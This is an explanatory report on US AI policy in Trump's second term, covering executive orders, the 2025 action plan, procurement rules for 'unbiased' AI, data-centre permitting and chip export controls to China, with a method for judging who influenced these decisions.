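# AI policy in the second Trump administration: its direction, its main decisions and who influenced them

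## How a president makes AI policy and how influence on it can be shown

Since Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025, his administration has repealed Joe Biden's AI rules, promoted data centres and exports of American AI technology, and fought state AI laws. In 2026 it began to examine frontier models (general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached) before release, and in June it forced the developer Anthropic to withdraw two of them for more than two weeks. Congress has passed no general AI law during this term, so almost all of this rests on powers the president already held.

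Advisers, investors, company leaders and campaigners have received credit or blame for these decisions. It is hard to establish whether they deserve it, partly because some of the tools the president used leave almost no public record, while others leave a long one.

### What a president can do without a new law

A president's most visible tool is the executive order, a written instruction to federal agencies. According to Richards (2021), in *Executive Orders*, a guide for members of Congress, an order has legal force only if it draws on a power that the Constitution gives the president or that Congress has delegated. Courts still sort disputes over presidential power with a scheme that Justice Robert Jackson set out in 1952, when the Supreme Court struck down Harry Truman's seizure of the steel mills. Jackson wrote that a president is strongest when Congress has authorised the act and weakest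 when acting against Congress's will. He called the area in between, where Congress has stayed silent, a "zone of twilight". A president who wanted to license AI models by order alone would be in that zone at best. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) argues that the courts would stop such a scheme at once if it lacked even an arguable basis in statute.

An executive order cannot override state law either. Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws directed federal officials to work on lawsuits, grant conditions and a draft bill, but it did not itself preempt (override) any state law, as *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (Bullock 2025) explains. The next president can also revoke an order with a signature.

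An official who drafts an executive order can shape much of it without changing the president's mind about anything. Under a procedure that John F. Kennedy set in 1962, the White House budget office circulates a draft to interested agencies and Justice Department lawyers check it before it goes to the president. Richards reports that three drafts and three rounds of comment are common, and that presidents seldom take part at this stage. There is no penalty for skipping the procedure, and presidents have skipped it.

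Export controls bind companies directly and quickly. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can forbid a company to send specified goods, software or technology abroad without a licence. Releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States also counts as an export, known as a "deemed export". The bureau can impose a licence requirement on a single company overnight by sending it an "is informed" letter. Congress made this easy by exempting most export-control work, in *50 U.S.C. § 4821*, from the main provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act, under which agencies normally publish a proposed rule, take comments and defend the result in court if sued.

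Congress did not settle whether using an AI model counts as an export. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks the law applies most clearly to a model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it up. But someone who types questions to a model over the internet never receives the weights. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to cover remote access, which suggests its members doubted the existing law did. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the bureau had treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. When Commerce used a letter against Anthropic's models in June 2026, the company negotiated instead of suing.

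As a customer, the government can write terms into its contracts. *License to model* (2026), a briefing by the law firm HSF Kramer, describes proposed terms that would let agencies use any AI tool they buy with almost no restriction from the seller. Such terms apply only to firms that want federal business, though they may put enough pressure on a large AI company. The government can also bar a supplier from some government contracts by designating it a supply-chain risk, which is a finding that it endangers national security. A designation needs a basis in statute, and Rozenshtein calls the attempt to apply one to Anthropic "legally dubious".

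The president can put pressure on states by attaching conditions to federal grants. Mondaq's *Executive Order on AI Policy Sets Up Likely Litigations* lists constitutional limits on such conditions, including that they must be unambiguous, relate to the federal interest in the programme, and not amount to compulsion. In November 2025 a federal court in Rhode Island threw out an attempt to make transport grants conditional on help with immigration enforcement. Bullock thinks states would have plausible arguments if the administration withheld broadband money over their AI laws, but warns that Congress shielded decisions about that money from most review. By one estimate, more than $21 billion is at stake. A condition can work even if a judge would eventually strike it down, because a state might drop a bill to avoid years of delay in court.

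The Justice Department can also sue a state. To win, it must show that the state's law conflicts with the Constitution or with federal law, but there is little federal AI law. The favoured constitutional argument is that state AI laws burden trade between states too heavily. Bullock thinks this argument is unlikely to succeed, because the Supreme Court held in 2023 that state laws that affect trade between states generally stand unless the state is deliberately favouring its own businesses.

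That leaves voluntary agreements, which need no statute and which no court will enforce. Their force comes from the president's other tools. HSF Kramer describes the June 2026 order, under which developers may give the government early access to their most capable models, as voluntary but backed by the threat of export controls. Just Security argues that large developers can also gain from such a scheme, because official standing as "trusted partners" protects them against smaller competitors. A company may therefore sign out of fear, for advantage or because it agrees, and its signature alone doesn't show which.

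### What Trump inherited

Biden had used several of these tools for other ends. His 2023 executive order directed a wide range of agencies to work on AI. His Commerce Department also tried to make developers of frontier models report to the government under section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the government gather information from industry. Bullock calls the attempt controversial. Commerce also housed the AI Safety Institute, which tested models. In January 2025, days before Biden left office, the department published the Framework for AI Diffusion, which Reason's *Trump Is Repeating Biden's AI Mistakes* describes as a global licensing regime for advanced chips and closed AI models. The framework capped chip exports country by country and put model weights on the export control list for the first time. Trump revoked the 2023 order, also in January 2025, and Commerce announced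 in May that it was rescinding the chip rule. The institute continued under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Undoing these measures didn't require a vote in Congress because Congress had not written any of them into law.

### The offices that recur

- The Office of Science and Technology Policy, the White House science office under Michael Kratsios, advises the president on technology and helps to draft AI plans and proposals for Congress.
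- The National Economic Council coordinates economic policy from inside the White House, and one of its officials, Ryan Baasch, works on overriding state AI laws.
- The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, coordinates federal policy on cybersecurity.
- The Treasury, under Scott Bessent, is responsible for the financial system and has a leading role under the June 2026 order.
- The Commerce Department, under Howard Lutnick, administers export controls and houses CAISI.
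- The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, buys and uses AI for the armed forces under Pete Hegseth.
- The chief of staff, Susie Wiles, runs the White House staff and has a large say in who reaches the president.

Formal duties are at best a rough guide to who influences AI policy. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*, published in June 2026, reports that Amazon took its worries about Anthropic's models to Bessent, who does not oversee AI testing. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, pointed out that the June 2026 order gives Commerce only a consultative role in designing the tests. Commerce nevertheless stopped Anthropic's release.

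### Why a match between advice and decision proves little

Political scientists usually define influence as a causal link between what someone wants and what then happens. Preferences and outcomes are often easy to document, but the link between them is not. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) repeats a warning from earlier research that a rule can suit a group without the group having captured it. When a president does what an adviser wanted, there are at least three possible explanations.

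The adviser may have persuaded the president, or the president may have appointed the adviser because they already agreed, in which case the advice changed nothing. Both may also have reacted to the same outside event, such as a cyberattack or a rival country's new model, and the president would have acted in much the same way with a different adviser.

David Sacks, the investor whom Trump chose in December 2024 to advise on AI and cryptocurrency, is an example of how hard it is to tell persuasion from prior agreement. *Trump Taps David Sacks as AI and Crypto Czar*, a note from that month by the law firm Mintz, describes Sacks as already known for opposing heavy regulation and Trump as having campaigned on deregulation, so the two seem to have agreed on AI beforehand. But the note also credits Sacks with persuading Trump, who had called cryptocurrency a "scam", to support it. Since an adviser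 could share a president's view on one issue and change it on another, his influence has to be assessed separately for each decision.

Even if an official already supported a policy before anyone lobbied for it, whoever secured that official's appointment may have influenced the decision. Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, counts the selection of decision-makers as one of four channels of influence, along with direct lobbying, campaigns to change public opinion, and the power businesses have because governments want their investment. This last channel is especially hard to study because officials may give an industry what it wants before anyone asks, leaving no lobbying to find.

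### What would tell the explanations apart

In an invented case, a president calls safety tests for delivery drones a waste of money in January. In February an adviser named Hale sends the president a memo proposing tests for every drone above 4.3 kilograms. In March a drone falls on a crowded stadium. In April the president orders tests for every drone above 4.3 kilograms.

The memo and the accident both came before the order, so either could have led to it. The president later departed from his January remark, which is evidence that he didn't already agree with Hale, unless the remark was for show. Now suppose that after the accident the transport secretary argued for a voluntary code and lost. Hale and the secretary had seen the same accident and wanted different things, so the accident may explain why the president acted but not why Hale's plan won. The memo is a documented contact, but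 presidents receive so many memos that it would be weak evidence by itself. The unusual threshold of 4.3 kilograms is stronger evidence. Neither the accident nor the president's earlier views would explain that number, so it very probably came from the memo, unless Hale and the drafters both copied it from somewhere else.

Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, names these differences in strength. Timing is a "hoop" test: an explanation must pass it to remain possible, but passing does not confirm the explanation. A "smoking gun", like the copied threshold, confirms an explanation, though its absence only somewhat weakens the case. A bare record of a meeting is closer to a "straw in the wind", which makes an explanation slightly more or less likely. The fourth kind, "doubly decisive" evidence, confirms one explanation and eliminates the rest, and it is rare in politics. In a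 2019 addendum, Collier also accepted the political scientist Sherry Zaks's correction that rival explanations need not exclude one another. In the drone case, the accident and the memo both contributed to the outcome.

Failing to find contact between a group and officials does not prove that the group had no influence, because much lobbying happens in private. Dür warns researchers not to conclude that influence was absent just because they found no proof of it. A group that lost may also have had influence, since it may have prevented an outcome it would have liked even less.

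### The kinds of evidence and their weaknesses

Dür compares three ways of measuring influence. Tracing a decision step by step tends to understate influence, because some steps leave no record. Comparing outcomes with what each group wanted tends to overstate it, because a group can get what it wanted for other reasons. Asking people who they think was influential measures reputation, and those people have reasons to exaggerate or hide their own part. Dür recommends combining the methods, which is sensible but doesn't settle what to do when their results conflict. The sources on Trump's AI policy also have weaknesses.

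| Kind of evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Executive orders and official plans | Some parts have no legal effect, and agencies never carry out some orders |
| Trade rules, licences and sales figures | Letters to single companies stay secret |
| Votes in Congress | A vote reveals a position and seldom the reason for it |
| Court records | Each side pleads its own case, and judges rule on legality, not on who wanted the policy |
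| Agency practice, such as model testing | Much of it is classified or unpublished |
| Company pledges | Nobody can enforce them, and signers often report on their own conduct |
| Written requests set beside outcomes | A match does not establish a cause |
| Insiders' accounts | Memory fails, and speakers have interests to protect |
| Ethics, lobbying and donation records | They document money and access, not effect |
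| Polls and elections | They supply a motive without showing that the president acted on it |

Some of these weaknesses are larger than readers may expect. Good Authority's *Good to know executive orders and their cousins* notes that some orders are "effectively plans to make plans", and that the share of their text with no legal effect has grown sharply over the past 15 years. Dür cites an American project covering 98 issues in which a group's financial resources were a poor predictor of its success. Tran and colleagues cite an analysis of 854 federal rules in which about two thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text.

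How much evidence of influence exists depends on the policy tool. An ordinary regulation leaves a published proposal, a file of comments and a final text to compare them with. An executive order leaves only the final text, unless someone leaks drafts. "Is informed" letters leave even less. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) points out that the government does not publish them, and the public could read the one to Anthropic only because Bloomberg obtained it. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the export-control bureau, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and that no such review was required. Other departments therefore did not have to put their views in writing.

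## What the orders and plans of 2025 say and what followed from them

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. It was one of many revocations listed in Executive Order 14148, where it appears at section 2(ggg), according to the notes to the US Code on Counsel Stack. The revocation ended Biden's instructions but did not undo the memos and programmes that agencies had already produced under them. Three days later, Trump addressed these in Executive Order 14179.

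That order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), gave the main work to the president's science adviser, his national security adviser and the Special Advisor for AI and Crypto, David Sacks. They had to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify whatever might obstruct the new policy, which was to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Agency heads then had to suspend, revise or rescind those items "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law". The same three officials had 180 days to write an action plan. The budget office had 60 days to revise two Biden-era memos on how agencies use and buy AI.

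These commands bind agencies, but loosely. Officials decided for themselves what counted as an obstacle, so the Commerce Department could keep its model-testing institute. A closing clause denies outsiders any right to sue over compliance, so it was up to the White House to object if an agency did nothing. The order also shows that Sacks had a formal role in the plan from the first week, but not whether he changed anything in it.

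Vice President JD Vance made the public case for the policy on 11 February 2025, at an international AI summit in Paris. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and the United States declined to sign the summit's closing declaration. He also argued that heavy regulation would unfairly benefit incumbents, presumably because large companies can afford compliance staff that a start-up can't. The speech did not bind any agency. The White House quoted his argument about incumbents in its action plan five months later, but that is poor evidence that Vance persuaded anyone, since Trump had revoked Biden's order three weeks before the speech.

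### How agencies use and buy AI

The budget office issued its replacement memos on 3 April 2025, ten days late. M-25-21 covers how agencies use AI and M-25-22 covers how they buy it. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025), a law-journal article, classes such memos as "intermediate instruments", which turn general principles into structures and procedures. AGORA's *Memo 25-21* (2025), an entry in a database of AI policies, lists each agency's main duties under the first memo, which are to write an AI strategy, appoint a chief AI officer and manage the risks of "high-impact" uses.

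Much of this came from Biden, whose 2024 memo had also required chief AI officers and safeguards for risky uses. But the administration presented the change as cutting red tape. In *White House Releases New Policies on Federal Agency AI Use and Procurement* (2025), Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, blamed slow adoption largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes".

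Agencies did not always do what the memos required. M-25-21 kept the requirement to publish a yearly list of AI uses. At the start of 2025 the list had 2,133 entries, excluding the military and intelligence agencies. *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026) reports that the administration took the existing information off AI.gov soon after Trump returned, and that the November 2025 deadline for a new list passed with nothing published. By March 2026 some agencies had posted their own lists, but the combined one was still incomplete. Hickok's organisation campaigns for stricter rules on government AI, but it is easy to check whether the deadline was missed.

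### The action plan

The White House published the action plan on 23 July 2025, a day after the 180-day deadline. Michael Kratsios, Sacks and Marco Rubio signed it, Rubio as acting national security adviser. *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) lists its proposals under the heading "Recommended Policy Actions" and does not by itself oblige any agency to carry them out. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* counts 103 recommendations, while GovCIO's *One Year Later* puts the number at "more than 90".

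The plan has three pillars. The first, on innovation, contains the research agenda and most of the deregulation. The second covers data centres, chip factories and the power grid. The third, on diplomacy and security, combines promotion of American exports with tighter controls on what China can buy.

On deregulation, the White House wanted its science office to ask businesses and the public which federal rules hinder AI, and the budget office to work with agencies on removing them. It wanted a review of the Federal Trade Commission's Biden-era investigations, and of past orders and settlements, in case any "unduly burden AI innovation". It proposed removing references to misinformation, climate change and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) from the government's voluntary guide to managing AI risk. It also wanted agencies to restrict AI-related grants for states whose AI laws might make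 the money less effective, while promising not to interfere with "prudent" state laws. The science office issued its request for information in September 2025, and the December 2025 order on state laws returned to the idea of restricting grants.

The same document also discusses AI's risks at some length. In the passage on evaluation, the White House wanted CAISI to test frontier models for national-security risks, including help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, nuclear and other weapons. It reasoned that because American models are ahead, their risks preview what foreign adversaries will soon have. CAISI was to do this testing "in partnership with frontier AI developers", but no developer had to submit a model. CAISI was also to check foreign adversaries' models for back doors, and Chinese models for agreement with Communist Party talking points.

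America's AI Action Plan says that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" and that this makes advanced AI hard to use where lives are at stake. It recommends a programme under DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to study interpretability (working out why a model produces a particular output), ways of controlling AI systems, and resistance to inputs designed to make them fail. The Federation of American Scientists, which had argued for such research, welcomed the plan's wider research agenda as forward-looking.

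The biosecurity passage is stricter. Laboratories can order custom-made DNA by post, and a malicious customer might order part of a dangerous pathogen. The White House proposed requiring every institution with federal research funding to buy only from suppliers that screen the sequences and verify their customers. It also wanted this requirement enforced, rather than left to voluntary attestation. Hopkins's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* lists enforcement among the main provisions. The requirement would be a binding condition on grant recipients, but it still has to be written. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* describes screening that relies on industry standards and on other requirements for federally funded research, with federal technical standards not yet integrated into the industry's protocol.

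The White House also backed open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, because start-ups, researchers and agencies with sensitive data can run them without depending on one supplier. It hoped American open models would become the global standard. It added that whether and how to release a model, open or closed, is "fundamentally up to the developer", but eleven months later the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models.

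Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* reports that officials expected agencies to carry out the plan within 6 to 12 months. After a year, the Wilson Center found progress on most of the recommendations, but work on infrastructure, energy, procurement and exports was still under way. GovCIO found that several recommendations had become working federal programmes. "Progress" is a generous measure, since it can mean anything from a first meeting to a finished rule. Stanford HAI's *Inside Trump’s Ambitious AI Action Plan* had noted at the start that many provisions lacked timelines or funding.

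### What a vendor must show under the "woke AI" order

Trump signed three executive orders along with the plan. Executive Order 14319, on procurement, has the longest series of follow-up documents, which show what happened to its wording over 15 months.

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025) complains that developers had built ideology into their models, citing an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings. Trump conceded that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market, and confined the order to what agencies buy. Agency heads may buy only large language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions truthfully and admitting uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that a model must not slant its answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI", and that developers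 must not intentionally encode partisan judgments in its output.

The neutrality rule has a large exception. A developer may encode such a judgment if the user asked for it or can readily find out about it. The order also told the budget office to let vendors comply by disclosing the model's system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before any conversation), its specifications or its test results. A vendor could therefore comply with this principle by disclosing its model's slant.

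The budget office's guidance was due on 20 November 2025 and came on 11 December. Under OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a company that offers a chatbot to an agency goes through roughly these steps:

1. It hands over its acceptable-use policy, a model, system or data card (a summary of training, risks and test scores), and guidance for users. It also provides a way for users to complain about biased output.
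2. If the agency wants more, perhaps because the public will use the chatbot, it can ask about training, system prompts and content filters. It can also ask for the results of bias tests, such as pairs of matching questions on political topics.
3. The contract makes these requirements material to eligibility and payment, which gives the agency grounds to terminate it.
4. If a user reports a violation and the company refuses to correct it, the agency can terminate the contract for default. Under the original order the company then also pays the cost of removing the model.

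The guidance narrowed the order in some ways. The minimum it requires is mostly paperwork that large developers already publish, agencies should avoid asking for model weights where practicable, and the guidance expires after two years unless the budget office extends it. National security systems are exempt, though the office encouraged agencies to apply the guidance to them too. Agencies need to amend existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", and at the latest before extending them. The guidance widened the order in other ways. Agencies should use it, where practicable, when they buy image and voice generators, and they must have procedures for their own staff to report biased output. They may also ask about any change a developer made to comply with a government other than the federal one, which as worded includes American states as well as foreign countries.

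Hickok objects that vendors in effect assess their own models, because the office relies on their documents and test scores and doesn't require independent evaluation. Her main example is Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI, which agencies could buy for $0.42 each under an 18-month contract from September 2025. A coalition that included her organisation had told the budget office that Grok produced conspiracy theories and Holocaust-denial talking points, and so broke Trump's order, but agencies went on using it. Kratsios had told a Senate subcommittee that the consequences for selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh", but as of March 2026 Hickok had seen none. Grok was an obvious case to examine if officials were applying the order evenly, and there is no public sign that they examined it. Hickok's complaint that reports of bad output mostly reach only the vendor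 is less convincing, since the guidance requires a reporting process inside each agency.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, then had to turn the principles into contract language. It published drafts in March and June 2026 and a final clause on 28 September.

| Text | What the vendor owes | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Order, July 2025 | A model that complies with both principles | Cost of removing the model, after time to fix the fault |
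| Budget-office guidance, December 2025 | Documents, with more on request | Termination for default |
| GSA draft, March 2026 | "Commercial efforts" to ensure compliance | Reasonable removal costs |
| GSA draft, June 2026 | Compliance, with no such qualifier | Removal costs up to a cap set in each contract |
| GSA final clause, September 2026 | "Reasonable efforts" at accuracy and objectivity | Removal costs up to 25% of the affected order |

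Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) point out in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that neutrality was the only area where GSA became stricter in its June draft. In the same draft, GSA dropped its demand for a licence to use AI "for any lawful Government purpose", the term that had most alarmed sellers with safety restrictions on their models. By September it had loosened its neutrality requirements too. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the phrase "unbiased AI principles" had mostly disappeared, along with the ban on partisan judgments. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) adds that the clause now applies only where a language model is a "material feature" of the purchase.

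The political test remains in another form. GSA kept the right to run its own automated checks for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and it can now suspend a model at any time. The June draft had allowed suspension only until the vendor fixed the problem. Vendors no longer promise neutrality, but they can still lose business if officials decide that their models are slanted. That may be why the contractors and lawyers in *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) were relieved by the text but still worried about how it would work in practice.

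The clause took effect on 19 October 2026. GSA issued it as a deviation from its own regulations, which let it skip formal rulemaking for now, though MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that a full rule with public comment will follow. The clause seems to require less than Trump's order, which still instructs agency heads to put both principles into every contract for a language model. A contracting officer could add the missing terms, but if none does, no outsider can sue to require them, because the order bars lawsuits.

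These drafts also offer more direct evidence of influence than is available for most of the 2025 texts, because the binding text changed after specific requests and in line with them. Over the summer Nvidia's head of external affairs, Bruce Andrews, wrote that obligations "should follow the data, not the model's authorship". In the final clause, GSA applied its requirements only to subcontractors that handle government data. FedScoop also noted that one new definition resembles a test that Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, had proposed at a GSA session in July. GSA received more than 75 comments, so other commenters may have asked for the same things.

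### Data centres and power

The second July order, Executive Order 14318, is about permits for data centres. It also revoked an order on AI infrastructure that Biden had signed on 14 January 2025, six days before leaving office. Trump had left it in force for half a year. The two orders overlap, since Biden's also told agencies to offer federal land for AI data centres.

Trump's order covers data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI, about the average consumption of 80,000 American homes, along with the power plants, transmission lines and factories that supply them. A project qualifies for favourable treatment if its sponsor commits at least $500 million or if it adds more than 100 megawatts of demand. It can also qualify on national-security grounds or because a cabinet secretary selects it. Agencies must look for ways to exempt such projects from full review under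 the National Environmental Policy Act, the law that makes them study environmental effects before they approve or fund a project. They must presume that federal funding for less than half of a project's cost does not trigger any review under that law. The Commerce Department must also set up financial support, which may include loans, grants and tax incentives.

All of that binds agencies. The action plan goes further, but only as advice. It recommends exploring a nationwide Clean Water Act permit, so that developers would not need to notify the government before each project, and loosening Clean Air Act rules. For the grid, it calls for keeping old power plants from closing early, moving more electricity through existing lines, and quickly connecting new sources that can run on demand. It names geothermal, fission and fusion as promising and leaves out wind and solar.

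The Energy Department moved quickly on federal sites, naming four on 24 July 2025: Idaho National Laboratory, the Oak Ridge Reservation in Tennessee, the Paducah uranium plant in Kentucky and the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. Private developers must still finance the buildings and find electricity for them. The department had begun acting on power supply before the plan existed. In May 2025 it used emergency powers to keep the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan running, days before its owner was due to close it. Its stated reason was the reliability of the Midwestern grid, so the action is consistent with the plan's advice but did not result from it.

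### Exports, the Genesis Mission and research budgets

The third July order, Executive Order 14320, gave the Commerce Department 90 days to create an American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose packages of chips, models and software for foreign buyers, and the government provides financing and diplomatic support for the packages it selects. The next section covers what the programme has sold, along with the trade figures.

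On 24 November 2025 Trump signed an order for the Genesis Mission, which took up the plan's recommendations on AI in science. It requires the Energy Department to connect its laboratories' supercomputers, the government's scientific data and AI models into one research platform. The department had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific problems to work on, and 270 days, until late August 2026, to try to show the platform working on one of them. The order binds the department, but an executive order cannot provide funding, so the department could proceed only as far as its budget allowed.

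The action plan gives the National Science Foundation a role in automated laboratories, secure access to data, computing for academics, AI test sites and interpretability research. But the administration's budget request for the 2026 fiscal year proposed cutting the foundation from about $9 billion to $3.9 billion, and the Energy Department's Office of Science by 14% to about $7.1 billion. The request kept the foundation's AI research at existing levels, but the plan also depends on data and experiments from the sciences that would have lost funding. Research funding held up mainly because Congress rejected most of the cuts in January 2026, giving the foundation $8.75 billion and the Office of Science about $8.4 billion.

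### Deregulation with safety removed, or with a security agenda

People who read the plan in July 2025 disagreed about what it was. Biometric Update's *White House AI action plan charts high-stakes path to global dominance* put concerns about safety, civil liberties and privacy in its headline. Much in the text supports those concerns. The White House described regulation mostly as an obstacle, Biden's attempt to make developers report to the government had ended, and the deletions from the risk guide concerned social harms that Biden's officials had cared about.

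Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favours AI safeguards, took nearly the opposite view. Its *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan* places the call for investment in interpretability, control and robustness "at the heart" of the plan and describes many provisions as part of an emerging bipartisan consensus. Stanford HAI also saw continuity with Biden's policies on model evaluation, access to computing and AI for science.

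This disagreement is partly about what "safety" means. The plan kept, and in places added to, protections from weapons, cyberattacks and foreign sabotage, but it mostly dropped protections from discrimination, surveillance and misinformation, except for sexual deepfakes and forged evidence in court. The disagreement is also about whether the security measures were binding. A sceptic can accept that the security passages were sincere and still point out that they required nothing of developers. The requirements the White House did propose were aimed at exporters, government contractors and laboratories with federal grants. On the text alone, "deregulation with a security agenda" is the more accurate description, but in 2025 that agenda consisted largely of research and voluntary testing.

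The AI Action Plan, which Sacks signed in July 2025, already advised the government to test frontier models for cyber and weapons risks, so the people credited with changing the president's mind by lobbying the White House in spring 2026 did not introduce the idea. The plan did not suggest that the government might delay or stop a release. Whitford and Dress (2026), in *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan*, judged that the plan's emphasis on security had come to look prescient, but that the White House had departed from the plan in its response to the threat.

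## Chip exports in the rules, the licences and the sales figures

In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to help American companies sell AI abroad, and the action plan of the same month called for tighter controls on what China can buy. Both aims involve the same few products, and since April 2025 the administration has changed its mind several times about which of them China may buy.

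Developers train frontier models on tens of thousands of specialised chips running for months, and they need large numbers of the same chips to answer users' questions. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of these chips, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan. Chinese companies, above all Huawei, make their own but cannot match Nvidia in quality or volume. The Commerce Department can regulate chips shipped directly from Taiwan to China because they are made with American technology.

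### How a chip licence works

The export rules apply to chips above certain performance thresholds. The main measure, total processing performance (TPP), is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 does about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Since 2023, chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more have needed a licence for export to China, as have some weaker chips with high performance relative to their area.

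An exporter's chance of getting the licence depends on the review policy. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse unless the applicant shows why it should be an exception. Under case-by-case review, they weigh each application without that presumption. Commerce can therefore open a market by changing the review policy, without removing any chip from the control list. It can also keep refusing licences after appearing to open the market.

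### From the diffusion rule to the H20

The diffusion rule was Biden's global licensing scheme for chips and closed models. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. Companies had to comply by 15 May 2025, but on 13 May Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it.

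The rule then stayed in the regulations for 18 months. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reports that the bureau sent a replacement to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it about two weeks later. In May the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, concluded in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) that the announcement of non-enforcement was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to both houses before it took effect. Commerce had argued that it was only describing how it would use its discretion. The opinion did not revive the diffusion rule, and the bureau formally repealed it on 19 November 2026.

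Nvidia had designed the H20 chip for China, with a TPP of about 2,370, low enough to escape Biden's limits. On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 now needed a licence. Nvidia (2025) reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales for the quarter that ended that month, about 12% of its data-centre revenue, and a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use. Export law let the government impose the requirement privately, and the public knows about it mostly because securities law obliged Nvidia to report its effects to investors.

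In July the administration reversed itself, shortly after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump. The meeting may explain the reversal, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick tied the decision to a trade deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets. The administration issued licences in August, with an understanding that the government would receive 15% of the revenue. By the time Nvidia filed its annual report in early 2026, it had sold only about $60 million of H20s under the new licences.

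The suspension of an export rule that autumn is better evidence of a trade bargain. In September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms that those companies own. In November it suspended this "affiliates rule" for a year. Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* links the suspension to Trump's talks with Xi Jinping in South Korea, after which China suspended new restrictions on rare earths and magnets. Both governments suspended recent measures within days of each other, which is hard to explain by a chip company's lobbying alone.

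### The H200 and the January 2026 rule

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much stronger chip, to "approved customers" in China in exchange for 25% of the proceeds. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* traces the January 2026 rule to this announcement. The order of events suggests BIS was carrying out a decision Trump had already made.

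BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January and moved chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data, often limits how fast a model can answer. AMD's MI325X, the other chip the bureau named, has a TPP of about 20,900, so officials probably based the limits on existing products rather than on a judgement about how much computing power is dangerous.

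| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Review policy for China since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | About 2,370 | 4,000 | Case by case |
| H200 | About 15,800 | 4,800 | Case by case |
| Rubin (first production shipments in 2026) | About 140,000 | 22,000 | Presumption of denial |

The January rule allowed China to buy the H200, and how generous that looks depends on which chip it is compared with. The H200 has more than six times the processing power of the H20, which the government had blocked nine months earlier, but only a little more bandwidth. Rubin, which American companies were about to install, is nearly nine times as powerful as the H200.

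The conditions were strict as written. An exporter had to certify that sales to China would not delay any American order or divert factory capacity from American customers. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau could not exceed half of what American customers had received. The Chinese buyer had to screen anyone who would use the chips remotely, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test samples from every shipment. In a press release that quoted its head, Jeffrey Kessler, BIS argued for the change by saying that controlled sales "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

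### What BIS approved and what China received

On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published records that are normally secret. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) states that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS had approved more than 879,000. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) gives the exact number as 879,868. BIS granted the approvals between December 2025 and May 2026.

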